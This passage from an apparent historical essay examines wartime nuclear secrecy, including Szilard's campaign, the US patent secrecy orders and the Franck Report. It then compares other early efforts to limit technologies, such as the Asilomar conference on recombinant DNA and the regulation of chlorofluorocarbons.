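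Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's account of the scientists' efforts and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. Germany could not afford to separate uranium-235, since the American plants for it cost three times as much as the whole German V-2 rocket programme. The American plutonium works cost only about half as much as the V-2, so cost alone did not rule out a plutonium bomb. Yet the entire German nuclear project received about a two-hundredth of the V-2's funding. Popp and colleagues blame the lack of a German equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which left officials with nothing on which to base a decision about plutonium.

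The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow wrote in 1939 that there was no secret, because every large laboratory would get the same results. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that former Manhattan Project scientists made a similar argument against secrecy after the war, insisting that there was "no secret to be kept". Yet German physicists apparently never did the calculation that Frisch and Peierls did, though they were certainly capable of it and it took only a few days with published data. A rival can miss a result for years despite being able to find it, though nobody can count on this beforehand.

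Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by about the middle of 1940, and even then only with great luck. Germany also lacked a suitable cyclotron, the machine that Seaborg's group used to make the first traces of plutonium. By this estimate, though, secrecy mattered most in the spring of 1940. If German officials had received the carbon figure, Turner's prediction and a sound estimate of the size of a bomb that June, they would have had most of the argument for a programme while one could still have succeeded. Szilard's campaign kept the first two secret, and the British government kept the third secret.

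Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may have changed little in practice. The case that they changed little is stronger now than it was in 2015, because on either Walker's view or that of Popp and his co-authors, the missing papers were not what held Germany back. The judgement about their expected effect, given what was known at the time, still stands. In a discussion of American nuclear intelligence by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, one reviewer points out that the United States could be confident there was no German bomb only after its troops had reached German laboratories and scientists. Another observes that overestimating the German programme did little harm, while missing a real one would have been disastrous. A physicist deciding whether to publish in 1940 knew far less than the army did in 1945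 and had the same reason to be careful.

Secrecy also kept useful results from allies. The physicists who escaped from Paris to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice. Weart suggests that Anderson and Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon might have changed the British approach too.

### What silence gave away

Breit's committee withheld fission papers so thoroughly that a reader abroad could notice their absence. According to Popp and colleagues, the neptunium letter was the last American article on fission published during the war. Journals had published many articles on the subject in the preceding year and a half.

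In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and they published a short note about it in the *Physical Review*. By the usual account, Flyorov was serving in the air force early in 1942 when he looked through the foreign journals in a university library, expecting to see responses to the discovery. He found no responses and no other papers on fission, and the best-known American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and that April he wrote a letter to Stalin that helped to speed up the Soviet programme.

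It was reasonable to infer a secret programme from the missing papers, but not certain, since physicists in a war might also have left fission for radar. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a secret programme. If there is one, the papers will disappear 90 per cent of the time. If there is not, they will disappear 20 per cent of the time because people have moved to other work. When the papers disappear, the reader should raise the estimate to about 53 per cent. The censors could have weakened this evidence by continuing to print harmless papers on fission. Breit's plan allowed for that, but physicists would have had to keep writing them.

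Flyorov may not have made much difference either. Soviet spies were supplying information about the British and American work, and Jackson treats their reports as a real help to the Soviet programme. Those reports gave the government grounds for a programme even without Flyorov's visit to the library. There is little sign that anyone in Germany, where the silence could have done the most harm, drew the same conclusion from it. The Americans had noticed that German papers on fission became scarcer in the last months of 1939, but by then they already feared a German bomb.

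### Acting in 1939 instead of 1934 or 1941

When Szilard first proposed a secrecy pact in the mid-1930s, he complained that people would think action premature until it was too late. But physicists had no useful results to hide at that time. The pact would have covered his experiments with beryllium and indium, and physicists who had spent four years withholding unimportant results might well have lost patience by the time fission was discovered. The pact also would not have kept the discovery secret, because Hahn and Strassmann published it from Berlin. At most, success in 1935 would have given Szilard a list of people who had already agreed to the rules.

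By 1939 Szilard could point to a real reaction, and several leading physicists agreed within a few days of being asked to delay publication. But he had lost the chance to prepare them. He had about two months to invent the procedure, find the right people and persuade Fermi, while a competent group in Paris worked on the same experiment. The campaign may even have given the French a reason to hurry, since they learned from the cable of 31 March that the Columbia papers were already with the journal.

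If physicists had waited until 1941 to start withholding results, the work of spring 1940 would have appeared in print before the United States entered the war, including Szilard's reactor calculation, Anderson's thesis, the carbon figure and Turner's paper. Starting early made less difference after June 1940, because the fall of France had changed many minds and Bush's new research committee would probably have imposed some kind of review before long. Breit's conversations with Szilard and Wigner may have brought that review forward by several months.

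A few weeks in March 1939 may have mattered as much as the choice of year. The French published their first paper after waiting in vain for a cable that Szilard had promised. If a cable bearing Fermi's name had arrived as soon as Szilard and Zinn detected the neutrons, the French could not have said that it came too late or that only refugees on the edge of the group wanted secrecy. They would still have worried about leaks and needed money. But Szilard could not have sent such a cable, because Fermi first agreed to delay publication the day after the French paper appeared.

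## How war changed the acceptance of secrecy and of the weapon itself

In February 1939, Fermi thought a bomb was too unlikely to justify withholding a paper. Four years later, the US Army controlled what he and every other physicist on the American project could publish. War had made secrecy acceptable to most scientists and then compulsory. It had also changed the goal of people who feared the bomb from preventing it to getting it before Germany did. The rules and offices created during the war outlasted it, although the people who set them up had thought of them as temporary.

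A scientist could accept one of these changes and not another. Szilard wanted secrecy years before the war and opposed using the bomb on Japanese cities at its end. Fermi resisted secrecy at first, but in June 1945 he and three other physicists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

### Four stages of secrecy

In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein divided nuclear secrecy into four stages, which ran into one another between 1939 and 1943.

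| Stage | Who decided what stayed secret | What held it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship, from 1939 | Individual physicists | Persuasion |
| Community censorship, from June 1940 | Journal editors and Breit's committee | Editors' refusal to print |
| Civilian government secrecy, from about 1941 | Bush's research organizations | Government contracts and security rules |
| Military secrecy, from 1942–43 | The Army | Security officers and the Espionage Act |

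At each stage, secrecy depended on fewer people's consent. In 1939 Joliot could end the effort at secrecy by publishing. By 1943 a physicist who disagreed could at most leave the project, and he still had to keep quiet afterwards. This made the secrets much safer, but the physicists who had first held back their papers no longer had any say in when to release them. According to Wellerstein, even the Army's planners expected to end most of the secrecy shortly after the war.

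### The secrecy orders of 1940

Physicists were still agreeing to secrecy voluntarily at about the time that it became compulsory for inventors with no connection to the government. On 1 July 1940, soon after France fell, Congress revived a programme from the end of the First World War that let the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent for as long as necessary, if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". According to the law professor Picker (2014), the programme was meant to keep valuable inventions from the enemy and to let the government use them before it had granted a patent. Even so, the office openly granted Fermi's patent on slow neutrons on 2 July, and that December The New York Times reported that scientists had used the method to release energy from uranium-235.

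In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross reconstructed the procedure from government archives. An examiner in one of the Patent Office's 65 divisions picked out applications that seemed relevant to national defence. Reviewers from the armed services, the War Production Board, the wartime petroleum agency and Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) then considered them. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information.

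If any of the four agencies recommended secrecy, the office suspended the application and sent the applicant a standard letter forbidding disclosure. The applicant could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later, but could not appeal. At first, someone who broke an order lost only the right to a patent. From 1941 the penalty could also include two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and nobody could file an American invention abroad without permission.

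Any one of the four agencies could impose secrecy, but the office would lift it only when all four agreed, which took two to six months. The most cautious reviewer therefore decided, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each of four reviewers saw a danger in 5 per cent of harmless applications, and their mistakes were independent, about 19 per cent of harmless applications would become secret. In practice the reviewers often deferred to the armed services, so their mistakes overlapped, and they imposed no secrecy on most of the applications they saw. But an official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave a secrecy order in effect.

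By the middle of June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. The share was far higher in some fields. Among wartime applications that eventually became patents, orders covered 75 per cent of those on nuclear reactions, 45 per cent in cryptography, 38 per cent in radar and 29 per cent in synthetic resins and rubber.

On 30 August 1945, three days before Japan formally surrendered, a new Commissioner of Patents met the agencies to discuss how to end the secrecy orders quickly. He gave them 90 days to list the inventions they still wanted kept secret, and cancelled all the other orders on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

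### What the orders cost and what they protected

This mass cancellation allowed Gross to measure the effects of the secrecy orders. He identified 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total, from the records of three agencies. He compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because the cancellation did not apply to them. His results therefore describe temporary secrecy about things like radar and rubber.

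He first asked whether firms that had received many orders went on patenting in the same field after the war. In simplified form, his equation is

Y(i,t) = β(t) × S(i) + α(i) + δ(t) + error

Y is 1 if firm i filed at least one patent in the field during five-year period t, and 0 otherwise. S is the share of the firm's applications in that field from 1940 to 1945 that became secret. The term α accounts for lasting differences between firms, and δ for changes that affected all of them. A negative β means that patenting fell more, compared with the early 1930s, among firms with a larger share of secret applications.

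For 1946–50, β was −0.27. If the government had made three-quarters of one firm's applications secret and a quarter of another's, the first firm's chance of patenting in that field fell by about 13 percentage points more. The effect was almost as large in the late 1950s. For 1946–50, β was −0.40 among firms without OSRD contracts, while firms with contracts showed no clear effect. Among firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, it was −0.67.

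Firms with many secret applications were probably doing military work, but the collapse of military demand in 1945 does not seem to explain why they left the field. If it did, firms with OSRD contracts, which worked directly for the war effort, should have shown a large decline too. It is less clear whether the affected firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they cut back on research, because large firms would have reacted most if firms had only switched to trade secrets, but this evidence is indirect.

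Measuring the effect on later inventors was harder, because officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. To get around this, Gross compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 only for months. He compared each year's secret patents with open ones in the same field, among owners without OSRD contracts. Relative to open patents, the chance that a secret patent was ever cited was 13 percentage points higher for 1945 applications than for 1940 applications.

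The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Other inventors apparently missed a few years of follow-on work but did not lose the ideas permanently. OSRD contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

Gross had evidence of commercial use from only one firm, Du Pont. He searched its product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from unreviewed patents appeared in them. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 or 1946 catalogue, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

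The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that were new to patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of which came from secret patents. He counted how often they appeared in the text of other patents and in books Google has scanned. The use of stems from secret patents rose no faster than the use of other new stems until 1945, when it jumped. Other wartime security measures also helped keep the inventions secret, and Gross could not separate their effect from that of the orders. He also could not tell from word counts what spies passed on.

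The damage secrecy does to later invention matters when deciding how early to impose it. The longest secrecy orders did the most damage, and they lasted only about five years. A secrecy pact that began in 1935 would have had to last ten years to reach the end of the war.

### The power in peacetime

The government's wartime power to issue secrecy orders lasted until the national emergency formally ended in 1952. The Invention Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1951, kept the restrictions and penalties but let applicants appeal. It also limited each order to one year, after which the agency that had requested it could renew it.

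Officials have used this power sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 they issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during the war. But in 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect America's economic position as well as its defence. Business and legal groups replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. Officials had raised much the same worry about peacetime secrecy at the meeting of August 1945.

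### From preventing the bomb to having it first

Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Weisskopf all worked for secrecy in 1939 so that nobody would help Germany build a bomb. By 1943 all four were working on an American one. Their fear of Germany had not changed, but it now seemed a reason to build the bomb themselves.

Rotblat, the Polish physicist who had noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons, said he at first tried to forget the idea of a bomb, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease", as The Independent quotes him. Then he persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb too, because only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. He did not think the Allies should ever use theirs, even against Germany.

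A deterrent against a German bomb is worth building only while Germany might get a bomb, no matter how much money and work people have already put into the project. But a bomb built as a deterrent is just as useful to a government that wants to drop it on someone else or frighten a former ally, and the physicists had no way to hold the government to their reason for building it.

### When the fear of Germany ended

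Rotblat joined the British group at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, early in 1944. He soon heard an American general remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. He doubted that his work was justified but, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, kept going because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb long before, and he resigned. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

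*Rotblat* (2009) recounts that when he left, security officers had a thick file accusing him of being a spy with a contact in Santa Fe, and that his belongings vanished on the train journey home. According to Digital Commonwealth's catalogue entry for an interview with him, the authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone.

That ban probably mattered more than the accusation. He was one of hundreds of physicists, and his leaving could not delay the bomb because others could take over his work. He might have made more difference by telling his colleagues why he was leaving. Physicists had adopted secrecy to keep information from Germany, but because of it they now didn't hear that there was no German bomb to deter.

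Those who stayed had their own reasons, some of them good. Many did not know what Rotblat knew. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that American scientists had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe, so for those scientists the original reason held until May 1945.

But hardly anyone left in May either. Rotblat later said the most common explanation he had heard was curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they could discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

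Fear of Germany had started the atomic bomb project, but by 1945 most of its scientists could lose that fear and carry on with the same work. The war with Japan was a serious new reason to continue, since the United States was preparing to invade. No one in 1939 would have offered the other reasons, such as curiosity and career worries, for building an atomic bomb.

### The Franck Report and the petition

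Scientists who objected could also stay and argue. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton briefed the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago the next day. Within days, the physicist James Franck formed a committee there that included Szilard and Seaborg. It finished its report on 11 June, and the biochemist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it.

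Franck and his colleagues argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic facts were common knowledge and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium somewhere. They expected a nuclear arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and thought other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, though its spies had helped.

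They argued that if an international agreement could prevent nuclear war, a surprise attack on Japan might ruin the chance of one, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. They proposed to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use it on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They also argued that if no agreement was possible, the United States should delay the arms race as long as it could to build up its lead.

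Both arguments count against bombing Japan immediately, but they support different alternatives. A public demonstration would start the arms race just as surely as an attack would, so a government that expected no agreement on international control should have kept the bomb secret. The proposal for a demonstration therefore depended on the hope of such an agreement.

The report also answered two objections. The first was that scientists who had started the project were strangely reluctant to see the weapon used. The report replied that their compelling reason for starting it had been fear of Germany. The second was that the public would want a return on its money. The report replied that the country had large stocks of poison gas, and that polls showed most Americans opposed using the gas even to win the war sooner.

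On the other side, Fermi, Compton, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised in mid-June that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war. A test bomb could fail, or work without persuading Japan's leaders to surrender, and very few others would be ready. On 21 June the Interim Committee kept to its earlier decision.

In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Because the petition was secret, it had to go through official channels, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before Hiroshima. Bernstein notes that Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, prevented it.

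Secrecy kept Rotblat from explaining why he left, and Szilard, who stayed, could speak only to people who already had clearance. Neither man affected the decision. Secrecy also limited the debate after the war. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the government altered the Franck Report before releasing it in 1946. Among other changes, a censor softened a plea not to leave the decision to "military tacticians alone". The original wording might have embarrassed the Army, but it could not have helped anyone build a bomb.

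### Why nuclear secrecy lasted

On 14 August 1945, the day Japan's surrender was announced, the American government made public the story of radar, one of its most important secrets, but kept secret most of what it knew about making atomic bombs. The historian Peter Galison (2010) offers an explanation in *Secrecy in Three Acts*. Radar secrets went stale quickly, since the best set of 1943 was obsolete by 1944. But even a crude atomic bomb can destroy a city, so the knowledge of how to make one never stops being dangerous.

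Politicians also feared losing what they took to be America's secret. The first version of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which would have guaranteed the publication of basic science. Congress replaced it with one called "Control of Information". The Act created a category of "restricted data", which covered everything about making or using nuclear weapons and materials unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, even in peacetime.

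The definition was so wide that it could cover people who had never been told a secret. At a later hearing, a congressman asked whether a physicist who had never seen a classified document could break the law by writing a newspaper article. A lawyer replied that the same possibility troubled him. In 1939 physicists had decided for themselves whether their results were dangerous, but under the Act a result could be secret before its discoverer had told anyone about it.

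The history of secrecy orders only partly fits Galison's comparison of secrecy to a ratchet, in which wars expand secrecy and it is hard to reduce afterward. Officials had cancelled more than nine-tenths of the orders by the end of 1945, and between 1946 and 1948 the government released a good deal of nuclear research, including medical studies and the properties of every element lighter than thorium. The government kept secrecy about materials and weapons whose danger had no obvious end, under a law that set no end date for that secrecy.

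### Why international control failed

Bush, who had run its civilian stage, did not think secrecy could last. During the war he urged Stimson to set up international control before any other country had the bomb. Under such a system, the United States would have given up its own bombs.

Bush made his case to Truman in September 1945, in a letter that Wellerstein quoted to Grace. He wrote that America could not keep its science fully secret without changing its way of life, and could not hide results from Russia without hiding them from most American scientists. Russia would learn a great deal by spying anyway, while the United States would learn little in return. He argued that the real secrets were how to build the bombs and run the factories, and that sharing basic science would not reveal those. He admitted that sharing might look like giving up "the gun on our hip" during difficult negotiations,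 but said America could not actually draw that gun.

Wellerstein says that many people, including military men, supported international control at first but abandoned it when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. The American plan of June 1946 proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities, with the United States giving up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open itself to inspection while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet government wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could check for cheating.

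Franck and his colleagues had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. This was probably too hopeful, since the Soviet government was already working hard on a bomb and might have refused inspection on any terms, and Congress was passing its secrecy law that same summer. An earlier or more generous offer might therefore not have saved the plan. Still, wartime secrecy had made trust harder to build, because the Soviet government had learned about the American project from its spies and not from its ally.

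### What urgency can and cannot do

War led governments to act where years of warnings had not. Szilard could not raise £2,000 in peacetime, and the United States later spent roughly 200,000 times as much on the bomb. Lawrence accepted Breit's censorship but said he would have opposed it six months earlier. These cases seem to show that governments act on a technological danger only when they feel it is urgent, and that someone who foresees one should save her effort until then.

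A government at war uses its new powers to win, so wartime urgency helped those who wanted restraint only while restraint also hurt the enemy. The US government paid for a bomb and silenced the people who knew about it, both of which helped the war effort. Proposals to limit its own use of the bomb did not. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition failed at the height of the emergency, when the government was taking nuclear weapons more seriously than ever.

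Early effort can still be useful, because people in a hurry tend to use whatever plan is at hand. Congress responded to the fall of France by reviving a law from the previous war, and Breit built his review committee after long talks with Szilard about a scheme that had failed the year before. Someone who prepares a measure before a crisis may therefore have some influence over its details, including how it ends. In 1942 Congress tied its power over patents to the length of the war, and officials met to dismantle the secrecy orders within weeks of the end of the fighting. Nobody had written a similar limit into nuclear secrecy. It would have been easiest to add one during the war, when even the Army expected most of the secrecy to be temporary.

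## Limits on research and products in peacetime

In the 1940s most scientists accepted secrecy because they feared an enemy. In peacetime, someone who wants to limit a technology has to persuade colleagues and companies to give up something useful because of a danger that may never appear. People have managed this several times, but seldom long before they expected the danger to arrive.

### The search for very early action

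AI Impacts' list of early actions, which uses a fifteen-year test, has only four entries. Three are Szilard's: the secret patent, the campaign for secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt. The fourth, Wells's *The World Set Free*, is a weaker example because people write novels for many reasons besides acting against a risk.

*Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), by Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, looked for more examples. The group gathered 20 leads by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a bounty. Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each, rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and took a weighted average of the scores.

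| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | Action long before the expected threat |
| Feedback | 10 | Little chance to learn from mistakes on the way |
| Complexity | 5 | A solution that depends on a complex prediction |
| Novelty | 3 | A threat unlike earlier ones |
| Severity | 2 | A grave threat of global importance |
| Scientific concern | 2 | Little support from other scientists |
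| Specificity | 2 | A solution useful only against this threat |

The first two criteria carry more than two-thirds of the total weight. Acting at the last moment scored 2.75 points on the "years in advance" criterion, acting ten years ahead scored 7.1, and acting twenty years ahead scored 9.6.

Szilard, whom Korzekwa rated for comparison, scored highest with 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came next with 7.11. The average was 5.6. The 1975 Asilomar Conference, at which biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering, got 5.70 in the survey's table and 5.6 in its text. Korzekwa found no new case clearly as prescient as Szilard's, though he thought six might prove to be good examples.

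The leads scored worst on years in advance and on feedback. Even people who seemed to have only one chance had usually found something to learn from. Those who prepared New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss who planned a mountain fortress against invasion could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts concludes that either feedback will also turn up for the risks of advanced AI, or AI is an unusual case.

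The ranking is very uncertain. Korzekwa gave each case a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate. The high estimates were on average 80 per cent above the low ones, and more than half of them were above the best guess for Szilard.

A single factual error can also change a case's score substantially. The survey puts Fleming's warning more than 20 years ahead of the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. That is about right for pneumococcus, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942, three years before his warning. If Korzekwa credited the warning with twenty years of lead time and the correct figure was zero, its score would fall from 7.11 to about 4.0, well below Asilomar's.

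A list of this kind also depends on what people remember. They remember a warning if the disaster came or if the person who gave it became famous, but they may not notice a precaution that worked. The rater knows how most of the stories ended, so a lucky guess looks like insight, and a sensible precaution looks like panic if the danger never came. The survey also began with actions, so it missed everyone who foresaw a danger and did nothing. It therefore cannot show whether early action usually fails or people rarely try it, which is what AI Impacts most wanted to know.

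A few cases studied closely may be more informative than many studied for half an hour each. The four cases below differ mainly in how developed the technology was when people tried to limit it.

| Case | When people acted | Evidence they had | What they did | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, just before the experiments they feared | Arguments and very few data | A short moratorium, then safety rules | No disaster, but perhaps stricter laws |
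| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1974–87, after some forty years of sales | A chemical theory, then measured losses of ozone | Bans on spray cans, then a treaty | Severe losses of ozone, or a later treaty |
| Transmissible influenza | 2012 and 2014, after the first results | Experiments on ferrets, and laboratory accidents | Pauses, then reviews | More experiments of the same kind |
| Mirror-image bacteria | 2024, at least a decade before anyone could make one | Established biology, but no organism to study | A call not to build them | Nobody knows |

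### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and told Berg how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and decided not to go ahead.

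At that stage few laboratories had the skill to make such molecules. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method at a conference. The biologists there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which formed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee publicly asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment and to take care with a third. The two types included any experiment that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Everyone complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). MIRI published the study to check the popular account, in which scientists spotted a danger in advance and averted it.

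Berg's committee had advantages over Szilard, whose secrecy pact had collapsed in 1939. Its members were among the best-known molecular biologists in the world, and the Academy backed them. The committee asked for very little, partly so that others would accept it, and promised a conference to decide what to do next. Nobody had to hide results, and no laboratory thought a hostile government was about to overtake it.

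The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, after a seven-month halt. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because experiments that were already possible gave them enough to do. Asilomar therefore does not count as early action by the fifteen-year test.

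The participants proposed matching precautions to risk. Some experiments would need only ordinary care, others would need sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, and a few would have to be postponed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, based rules on these proposals and required its grant recipients to follow them. Companies followed the rules voluntarily, and more strictly than most universities did.

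Biologists learned little from the halt itself, since they had hardly more data in February than in July. They learned instead from the experiments that the rules allowed. Over several years, laboratories made huge numbers of recombinant organisms and nothing serious happened. Officials therefore relaxed the rules step by step, and high-school students now do some of these experiments.

Grace concludes that the conference probably did not prevent a disaster, because the dangers it addressed were almost non-existent. People disagree about whether it was nevertheless a reasonable precaution.

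Those who call the halt prudent argue that it made sense even if a disaster was unlikely, because it delayed a few experiments by seven months, while a new contagious gut disease could have killed a great many people. Most of the relevant scientists seem to have thought the concern worth acting on.

Others thought it unnecessary even then. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind, and voted against the organizers' statement at Asilomar. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that recombinant organisms would compete badly with natural ones, and biologists already knew that laboratory mutants tended to be weak. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the easier method, disliked the proceedings. Cohen recalled "a sort of witch hunt" in which people who disagreed were afraid to speak. If he was right, the large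 majority for the statement is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

A third view is that the scientists wanted to keep control of their field. Participants feared regulation by outsiders, and on the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, alarmed them by explaining who might have to pay if the research harmed anyone. They produced their recommendations the next day. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the scientists considered only the experiments they wanted to do. He also complained that the organizers would not print a dissenting group's views at length because signs of disagreement might have invited others to take over.

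Rules can be both prudent and convenient for the people who write them, so these motives do not show that the precautions were wrong. They do matter when judging what would have happened without Asilomar. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned some of the research for a time, and Congress considered legislation. Without Asilomar, the United States might well have passed a federal law, which would have been harder to relax than NIH's rules when the danger proved small. Avoiding such a law clearly benefited the scientists, but it benefited everyone else only if scientists could be trusted to set their own limits. Several of them admitted that people tended to see the risk in everybody's experiments except their own. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his.

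Grace also considers whether the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they delay the destruction by only about a month. Laboratories would have to cut the rate more than a thousandfold to have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding any escape for ten years. The weakened bacteria would have helped less than people hoped, because they turned out hardier than their designers believed. Grace doubts that the participants would have closed down a large part of their science because of a moderate, unproven risk.

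The conference had some lasting side effects. Its rules forced researchers from other fields, who had been handling microbes carelessly, to learn safe methods. But Baltimore thought that the fear of engineered weapons had drawn attention away from natural pathogens, which make better weapons. Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, criticizes the habit, which came out of the meeting, of equating physical containment with safety. That approach doesn't help with engineered crops or soil bacteria, which are made to be released.

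Scientists have rarely repeated the Asilomar approach. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a call by scientists for a moratorium until a meeting can sort out the issues, and counts at least two, along with several other possible cases. Berg and Baltimore believe the method works only if the disagreement is about science. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach now, because the field is larger and more competitive and there is more money in it.

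### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s to replace the poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, so companies soon used them in spray cans, foams and solvents too. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability lets CFCs last long enough in the lower atmosphere to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. In this way, one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light.

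Unlike the biologists' experiments, which could be stopped, CFCs were already in millions of homes, but their harm seemed a long way off. Scientists at first expected a noticeable loss of ozone only in the middle of the twenty-first century (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*), so the first limits were very early action by the fifteen-year test. Consumers boycotted spray cans, which accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries banned most of them by about the end of the decade. The rest of the world kept using them, and growth in other uses of CFCs soon made up for the reduction.

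In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and covered eight chemicals. Governments later extended it to more than 90 and replaced its partial cuts with a phase-out.

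Writers disagree about what made governments act. New Statesman (2012) concludes that science is not enough and that only a disaster spurs action. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate the opposite, calling the Protocol preventive action against "speculative future dangers" that rested on theories rather than proven facts (Benedick, 2005). Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, also finds that governments acted despite the uncertainty and with little public pressure. *The New York Times* printed about 20 stories on ozone in 1982, and in every other year he examined, ten leading newspapers combined printed fewer than that.

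The dates partly support both sides. The spray-can bans came years before the Antarctic discovery, so people began to act without a disaster. But the talks on binding cuts were stuck until the discovery made headlines. Benedick is right that negotiators had no proof of what caused the ozone hole, since the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. The hole may still have frightened them into agreeing, even though they couldn't yet explain it. MIRI's earlier *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* found that this might be a case of surprisingly swift action, but that people still argue about whether it was prompt enough.

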